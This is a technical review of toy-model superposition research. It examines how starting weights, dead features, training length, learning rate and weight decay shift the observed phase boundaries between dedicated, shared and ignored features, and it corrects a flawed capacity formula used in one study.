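Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 inputs for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), starting from a square with a little random noise. They chose this start so that runs would pass through arrangements with high losses. The loss curves have long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and the loss at each plateau matches that of an arrangement in the catalogue. A second set of 400 runs started from more varied weights, sampled from those that roughly fit 100 inputs. These runs had plateaus at the same levels.

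Most of the runs that began near the square never jumped. An appendix shows all seven runs from 30 seeds that did. Three ended as pentagons, two as full squares, two as squares that still had dead corners, and none as hexagons.

In each jump up to the pentagon that Chen and colleagues list, a left-out feature with a positive bias grows a column and either replaces a dead corner or becomes a fifth corner. A square with one dead corner and two such features first becomes a full square with one such feature remaining, and then a pentagon. A square with three dead corners and one such feature reaches only two working corners. The number of features that were not dead at the first plateau therefore determined how many the network stored at the end.

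A hexagon needs all six features to be alive, and none of the listed sequences starts with all six alive. Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during training, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower. They note that the jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

The hexagon does win when the weights are sampled instead of trained. Chen and colleagues drew weights from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution that favors weights according to how well they fit a given set of inputs. For n inputs, theory predicts that the most probable arrangement is the one with the lowest value of

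nL + λ log n + c,

where L is the loss and c depends mainly on the size of the weights. The local learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the pentagon leaves the three numbers belonging to its dead feature free. With few inputs, the pentagon's lower λ and c matter more. The two arrangements tie at about 600 inputs, and the samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700.

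Training used 1,000 inputs, well past the switch, and still stopped at pentagons or squares. The starting point also affected the sampling method. With 4,000 inputs, most chains began near a pentagon and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons depended mainly on where the chains had started.

### Four thousand runs from two starts

In a LessWrong post, Neubauer and Assis directly tested the effect of the starting weights. They used the same network, with six features and two dimensions, but varied the sparsity and compared two starts. One was a hexagon with columns of length √2 and biases of −1, which they describe as the best solution for very sparse data. The other was a 4-gon with random noise added. They ran 200 seeds from each start at each of ten sparsities, for a total of 4,000 runs of 20,000 epochs each.

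Their data differ from the data used for the original diagrams. An active feature always has the value 1. Every input has at least one active feature, and the sparsity S applies only to the other five. At S = 1 exactly one feature is active, and at S = 0.426 almost four are active on average. Their sparsity values therefore don't correspond directly to those on the axis of the original diagrams.

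| Sparsity S | Average number of active features | Arrangement with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | hexagon |
| 0.938 | 1.3 | pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | pentagon and 4-gon, about equally good |
| 0.811 | 1.9 | various 4-gons |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | triangles and 4-gons, with up to two negative biases |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | several shapes with nearly the same loss |

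The noisy 4-gons rarely became hexagons, even at the five sparsities where the hexagon is best. At S = 0.993, the best of the 200 runs from this start ended as a pentagon with its sixth feature near zero, so apparently none reached the hexagon. The worst stayed a 4-gon. Keeping the best of several runs, as Elhage and colleagues did, can't help if every start leads to a worse arrangement. Neubauer and Assis add that a few trial runs with larger steps reached the hexagon more often.

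Starting from the hexagon worked well even on dense data, where the hexagon that suits sparse data is no longer a good solution. The biases slowly rose above zero, the columns shrank, and many runs came close to the lowest loss that either start reached. The best runs from noisy 4-gons did about as well, so the two starts differed mainly in how often they produced such a good result.

However, some runs that started from the hexagon also failed. At S = 0.426, runs from this start ended with a mean squared error of about 0.15 or about 0.25. One of the networks with the higher error had become a 4-gon.

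At S = 0.811, both starts led to 4-gons, but the losses varied within each group. At S = 0.892, some networks formed pentagons and others 4-gons, and the losses varied more within each shape than between the two. A diagram colored by shape would look like a random mixture there, though a network's shape would matter little for its loss.

### Why the densest setting has no clear winner

In one passage, Neubauer and Assis describe the best solutions at S = 0.426 as pentagons with positive biases. In another, they describe the best solutions as a hexagon with positive biases and a triangle, which perform about equally well. In the triangle, one dimension represents a single feature and the other represents the remaining five. They count corners on the outline around all six columns, so a hexagon with one column slightly too short counts as a pentagon, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

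The near tie arises because the network is nearly linear on dense data, where positive biases keep almost all of the outputs above zero and the ReLU rarely changes them. A linear network can keep two combinations of the six features and has to use averages for the rest. For these data, its lowest possible mean squared error is 0.151 per feature. Neubauer and Assis report that the best trained networks ended "a little above" 0.15.

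As in the dense networks with 400 features, many combinations are equally good to store. A regular hexagon reaches the minimum exactly, and a triangle of the kind they describe can come within about 0.001 of it. The starting weights therefore affect the shape at this end of the range but hardly change the loss.

### Features that never recover

Dead features were common in the runs that started from noisy 4-gons, and Neubauer and Assis think they are the main reason those runs had a higher average loss. They call these features dead neurons, since each output unit belongs to one feature. Features were at risk if they began with a short column and a large negative bias. In one run at S = 0.671, such a feature stayed at its starting values throughout training while the other columns formed a triangle. In another run at S = 0.426, three of the six features ended with almost no weight and large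 negative biases.

A dead feature can't recover on its own because the ReLU blocks the gradient. If its output is below zero before the ReLU for every input, a small change to its bias or column leaves the output at zero. The bias affects nothing else, so its gradient is zero. The column also affects the outputs of other features, but the gradient from those outputs can only reduce its interference with them. The feature stays dead unless the other columns change enough to lift its output above zero for some input. A feature can get stuck this way at any density, not only in the band of the two-feature diagram where ignoring a feature remains a local minimum.

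Dead features are particularly harmful in dense data. At S = 0.426, each feature is active in about 65% of inputs, so an output stuck at zero has a mean squared error of 0.65. If the network left the feature out but set its bias to the mean, the error would be 0.23. In very sparse data, as in the networks of Guo and colleagues, the two errors are almost equal.

A dead feature looks the same in an observed phase diagram as a feature that is best ignored, because both have columns near zero. If biases start at random values, some points in the region where sharing is best could appear as "ignored". Starting all biases at zero removes this risk at the start of training, because every feature with a nonzero column then has a positive output when it is active alone, and so receives a gradient from the first step.

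### The hexagon missing from the catalogue

Neubauer and Assis started from a hexagon that is not in Chen and colleagues' catalogue. Its columns have length √2 and its biases are −1, while the catalogue's hexagon has columns of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. Neubauer and Assis say that their hexagon turned out to be the true minimum. They quote Zhongtian Chen's explanation that the earlier group had not classified it because it lies on a boundary where the loss is not analytic.

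A function is analytic at a point if a single power series reproduces it everywhere nearby. The ReLU breaks this condition wherever an output is exactly at the threshold. In a hexagon with columns of length √2, neighboring features have an overlap of 1, which the bias of −1 cancels exactly. Interference gets through and adds to the loss if the columns grow slightly, but stays blocked if they shrink, so the loss follows different formulas on the two sides. Chen and colleagues calculate their learning coefficients by expanding the loss around a critical point, which requires a single formula there. The square is on the same kind of boundary, and they had to treat it separately.

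But the two hexagons are also solutions to different problems. In Neubauer and Assis's data at S = 1, exactly one feature is active and its value is always 1. Their hexagon reconstructs this data perfectly, because the active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, its neighbors' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0, and the other three are negative until the ReLU sets them to 0.

With values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the same weights do poorly. A feature with value x produces an output of 2x − 1, or zero if x is below 1/2. Putting these weights into the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a loss of 0.083, which is worse than their hexagon (0.048) and their pentagon (0.069). The weights are not at a critical point either, because a small increase in the biases lowers the loss. So the catalogue is not missing a better hexagon for the data it covers.

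Even for binary data, the √2 hexagon is the best one only as S approaches 1. At exactly S = 1, hexagons with longer columns and a bias of 1 − ℓ² also give zero loss. Below that, inputs occasionally have two active neighbors. Of the hexagons with zero loss at S = 1, the one with the shortest columns handles these inputs best, and shrinking its columns further reduces the overall loss. At S = 0.964, the best regular hexagon has columns of length about 1.2 and biases of about −0.6. In the runs that started from the "optimal" hexagon, training therefore still had to adjust the column lengths and biases at most sparsities, but the starting weights already had the right shape and no dead features.

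### Choosing a minimum through the biases

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that negative starting biases can also be useful. Their model differs from the one behind the phase diagrams. A fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 dimensions, and a network with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, has to recover them. Each feature is active in one input in 64, so an average input has eight active features. They studied whether each neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one feature.

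When the biases started near zero, networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. With low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favor the view that these solutions are separate minima. They would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep changing after the loss had leveled off if a path of equal loss connected the solutions.

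In the trained networks, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the others mostly had positive ones, so the team tried starting all the biases near −1. No neuron is active at that value and no gradient flows, so every neuron starts out dead, like the features above. The team then applied a small weight decay to the biases alone, which pulled them slowly toward zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final weights would be a minimum of the ordinary loss.

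A negative starting bias led to highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with comparable loss. The exact value didn't matter as long as it was below about −√p, or −0.125 for these data. In that range, 30–50% of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature. Above it, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly.

The starting biases sometimes affected the loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than those that started near zero, and with more than 512 they had slightly lower losses. The method only partly worked on a second task, in which the network had to output the absolute values of features that could be negative. Several networks whose biases started at −1 still ended up with mostly polysemantic neurons (ones that respond to several features), and the more monosemantic networks had lower losses.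 Making the biases decay more slowly helped.

One measurement by Jermyn and colleagues shows how a starting choice can produce a false boundary. As the data became sparser, the number of monosemantic neurons rose until the density reached about 0.03, then fell. They attribute the fall to the training schedule, though it could be mistaken for a change in the best solution. In very sparse data, each feature appears so rarely that the negative starting biases had mostly decayed before the network learned much, so their advantage was lost. With slower decay, the networks stayed more monosemantic at these densities.

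### Sharing a neuron by chance

Random starting weights can make features share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023) describes this effect, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by Lecomte and colleagues is the later published version. The model resembles the original one, with a ReLU on the output and the same weights for compressing and expanding. But it has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden values. Each input contains a single feature, with the value 1.

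Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents each feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of having the same winning neuron. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both soon lose the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference and the features stay together as an antipodal pair. The signs are opposite about half the time, so n features should produce roughly n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 2.5 shared neurons, even though every feature could have its own neuron with 900 left over. In the experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity*, the number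 of shared neurons followed this formula as the number of neurons increased.

Sharing does not increase the loss in these data because two features are never active together. A commenter on the post expected the effect to shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together, as they do in the original model. The reply was that this would be worth testing. The published paper adds that noise in the neurons can also cause such sharing.

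The effect probably does not carry over to the original phase diagrams, because there an unnecessary pair can separate gradually. Suppose two equally important features form an antipodal pair while another dimension is empty. If one column turns by a small angle θ into the empty dimension, the overlap weakens and the loss falls by about p²θ²/6. Nothing in the original loss opposes the turn, so the columns keep moving until they are at right angles. In the other model, the penalty rises in proportion to θ, which outweighs a fall in loss proportional to θ² when θ is small. The penalty can therefore hold a pair together even if the two features sometimes occur at once.

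A neuron can come to respond to several features by chance, so Shi and colleagues argue that these responses don't show why it mixes them. Their definition of superposition also requires that the features' directions overlap and that a specified decoder can recover them. The stronger claim that a network holds more features than it has dimensions requires counting how many features the decoder can recover.

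## How do learning rate and training length change the observed boundaries?

A network with as many dimensions as features should end up with a dedicated dimension for each feature and no superposition, so it is a good control for training length. Bal trained the original ReLU model with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions, using three seeds at each of seven sparsities. But after 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features at S = 0.95 and 82% at S = 0.99 counted as superposed. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero.

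### How rare features fall behind

Bal's explanation is that a rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network seldom receives a gradient for it. Bal doesn't give the batch size, so the counts below assume 1,000 inputs per batch.

| Sparsity | Steps | Inputs with a given feature active | Inputs with a given pair active | Share superposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 75,000 | 3,750 | 8% |
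| 0.99 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 0% |

With batches this large, even a feature of density 0.01 appears in nearly every batch, but in only about ten of the batch's inputs. The other 990 provide no information about how to store the feature, so its average gradient is small.

A negative overlap between two features causes an error only when both are active, which happens in one input out of 10,000 at S = 0.99. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to remove negative overlaps grows as 1/p², where p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. Removing them therefore takes 25 times as long at S = 0.99 as at S = 0.95.

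Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, makes up for part of this slowness. Bal uses Adam in later experiments. This may explain why 8,000 steps were enough at S = 0.99, even though each pair of features had occurred together less often than in the short runs at S = 0.95, which left 8% of the features unfinished.

Random starting weights already look like superposition. Twenty random directions in 20 dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/20, which gives each feature a capacity of about 1/(1 + 19/20) ≈ 0.51. Bal counts a feature as dedicated only if its capacity is above 0.9, so training has to remove most of the overlap, which takes longest in the sparsest data. Stopping too early therefore adds false superposition at the sparse end of the diagram, next to the real superposition, and moves the boundary between dedicated and shared features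 toward denser data.

The boundary between ignored and shared features can move the other way if columns start near zero, because the gradient that makes a column grow is proportional to importance times density. In another experiment, Bal trained 32 features in eight dimensions at S = 0.95, with each feature's importance 10% lower than the previous one's. The network stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Those ten had importances below 0.1, so they would also have been the slowest to learn. Dropping them may well be optimal, but stopping training too early could produce the same pattern.

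### Forty to 160 features in 20 dimensions

Bal also trained networks with two, four and eight times as many features as dimensions, using the longer training only for the settings that needed it. The table shows the share of features that Bal classed as dedicated. The last row shows the largest possible share. Capacities can't add up to more than 20, so at most 22 features can have a capacity above 0.9.

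| Sparsity | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest possible | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In Bal's results, more crowded networks need more sparsity before superposition dominates. At S = 0.3, 74% of the features are superposed in the network with 40 features, and none are in the two larger networks. Bal notes this trend in the main text, but Bal's caption gives the opposite trend.

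Neither reading is safe, because seven of the nine nonzero shares are higher than capacity allows. The likely cause is Bal's formula for capacity,

‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Elhage and colleagues rescale Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator. Bal's version omits this step, so it equals the true capacity divided by ‖Wᵢ‖². The two formulas agree for columns of length 1, but Bal's overestimates the capacity of columns shorter than 1.

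In an example from Bal, the columns are [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0.000001, 0.000001]. The third column scores 1.0, although its correct capacity is about two trillionths. Bal attributes the high score to a limitation of capacity itself rather than to the formula, and adds a check on column length. But the check covers only features that score below 0.1, so a tiny column with a score of 1 still counts as dedicated.

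When the data is fully dense, the fault affects every feature. The network is then almost linear, and its best weights make WᵀW a projection, a matrix that equals its own square. The sum in Bal's denominator is the i-th diagonal entry of that square, so it equals ‖Wᵢ‖². Every feature therefore scores exactly 1, whatever the length of its column, while the correct capacities for 160 features average 20/160 = 0.125.

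A high "dedicated" share in the table therefore probably means the network still behaves linearly, which would also explain why the crowded networks seem to change at higher sparsity. In a linear network, each output fluctuates around the feature's mean, and the fluctuations shrink as more features share the dimensions. If we treat the outputs as Gaussian, roughly 7% of them would be negative at S = 0.3 with 40 features, 2% with 80, and 0.15% with 160. The ReLU therefore changes few outputs in the crowded networks until the data become sparser.

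The zeros at S = 0.8 and above are more trustworthy, because features stored in sparse data tend to have columns with lengths near 1. But the fault may have inflated the 82% in the control experiment. A column with a squared length of 1.2 scores 0.83 even if it is orthogonal to all the others, so some of those features may have had columns that were still too long. Longer training would correct those lengths too.

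### Diffuse sharing

With 160 features at S = 0.99, every feature scored about 0.08. Bal treats features that score below 0.1 as possibly missing, but the network was clearly storing these, since their columns had a mean squared length of 1.40. Each feature overlapped slightly with very many others, which Bal calls "diffuse sharing". Bal leaves open whether this is a separate phase.

Correcting the formula mostly answers that question. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives a capacity of about 0.11, which is close to the equal share of 0.125 and above the cutoff, so all 160 features are superposed in the ordinary sense.

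The arrangement resembles the full representation that Guo and colleagues found, where all features have columns of nearly equal length. Their simple formula gives a critical width of about 7 for these data, well below the 20 dimensions available. However, the formula assumes many more active features than the average of 1.6 here.

The loss of 0.136 that Bal reports also suggests that the network had found a good solution, since 20 antipodal pairs with the other 120 features ignored would have a loss of about 0.40. It is harder to say whether 8,000 steps were enough to reach the best arrangement, because the correct answer is known only for the control.

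### Jumps during training

Waiting for the loss to level off isn't a reliable way to tell whether training has finished either. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacity of every feature as one large network trained, with all its features ending up in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one capacity to another, and some swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these.

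A run that stops between two jumps can have a steady loss and tidy geometric shapes even though more training would lead to a different arrangement. Averaging over seeds doesn't fix this if most runs stop at the same stage.

Early stopping can also hide superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six features in three dimensions, divided into two groups of three that always occurred together. The network first learned a linear solution, then rearranged the features in several distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve. The features ended up as an octahedron of three antipodal pairs, each with one feature from each group. If training had stopped at the linear solution, the network would have looked linear even though superposition has a lower loss on this data. The features in the original phase diagrams are independent, so this linear stage may be less pronounced there.

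The 50 snapshots that Neubauer and Assis saved from each of their 4,000 runs show how much the timing of a comparison can matter. After 526 epochs on the denser data, some networks that started from a noisy 4-gon had lower losses than those that started from a hexagon. By epoch 3,243, the hexagon group's losses had fallen a lot, and at the end of training the best runs from the two starts were about equally good. One network from the hexagon group took a long time to reach a new loss level.

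### Learning rate

No published study seems to have repeated the original phase diagrams with different learning rates or optimizers, so we don't know how far their boundaries would move. The available evidence comes from related experiments.

The most direct evidence comes from Neubauer and Assis, who reached the hexagon more often in a few trial runs with a step size of 0.05 than in their main runs with 0.005, though they give no counts. The main runs used momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay. At the five highest sparsities, where the hexagon has the lowest loss, larger steps would bring the observed diagram closer to the derived one.

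It's unclear from the trial runs why larger steps helped. Larger steps may carry a network over a barrier that smaller steps can't cross, but they also take it about ten times as far in the same number of steps. Each epoch in these experiments was a single step on all 1,024 training inputs, so a fair comparison would run the smaller step size for 200,000 epochs instead of 20,000. If hexagons then appeared as often as they did with larger steps, the original small-step runs were too short.

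The learning rate can also affect which of several solutions with the same loss a network learns. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger saw this in a different model, where the learning rate changed how many neurons responded to only one feature. In such cases, the loss doesn't show whether a boundary has moved.

Guo and colleagues ran the best check on training length. They used Adam, raising the learning rate to 0.004 over the first 2,000 steps, lowering it to 0.0002 by step 20,000, and holding it there until step 30,000. The loss leveled off before the learning rate reached its minimum, and extending training to 50,000 steps changed none of the results.

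Each feature was also active far more often during their training than it probably was in Bal's short runs. Every batch contained as many inputs as there were features, so in the main experiments each feature was active in about 50 inputs per batch and about 1.5 million over the whole run. If Bal used the batch size assumed earlier, each feature in the 1,500-step runs at S = 0.99 would have been active 15,000 times.

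This check makes slow convergence an unlikely explanation for the group of ignored features, but it is weaker evidence against local minima. If the schedule was otherwise unchanged, the extra 20,000 steps all used the lowest learning rate, a twentieth of the peak. Steps that small are unlikely to move a network out of a local minimum. Training networks near the critical width at several peak learning rates would be a better test for local minima.

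### Weight decay

Longer training can correct a network that hasn't converged, but it can't undo the effect of weight decay, because the decay changes where training comes to rest. In plain gradient descent, a weight decay of γ has the same effect as adding γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For a feature with a dedicated dimension and an importance of 1, the best squared column length is then

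‖Wᵢ‖² = 1 − 3γ/(4p),

or zero if this is negative. With γ = 0.01 and a density of 0.01, the column shrinks to half its normal length even though the feature shares its dimension with nothing else. Any feature with a density below 0.0075 disappears. Weight decay therefore removes rare features first, in the very part of the diagram where superposition should be most useful.

Liu, Liu and Gore measured the effect in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions for 20,000 steps, using ten values of weight decay from −1 to 1. A negative value pulls each column toward length 1. They counted a feature as represented if its column was longer than 1/2.

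With negative values, the networks represented nearly all 1,000 features, while with large positive values they represented about as many features as they had dimensions. The pattern was similar at every width and for a wide range of feature frequencies.

A decay of about 0.5 came closest to giving each of the most common features its own dimension and dropping the rest. Smaller positive values could leave some superposition, and larger ones removed features that the network had room to store perfectly. When some features were much more common than others and the decay was close to 1, the number of represented features could fall below the number of dimensions or stop growing with width.

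These values aren't comparable with γ in the formula above, because Liu and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradients. But the learning rate still multiplies both the decay and the gradient steps, so lowering it shrinks both by the same factor and doesn't remove the bias toward short columns.

At the same width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower reconstruction losses. A diagram observed with strong positive weight decay would therefore show dedicated or ignored features where sharing has the lower loss.
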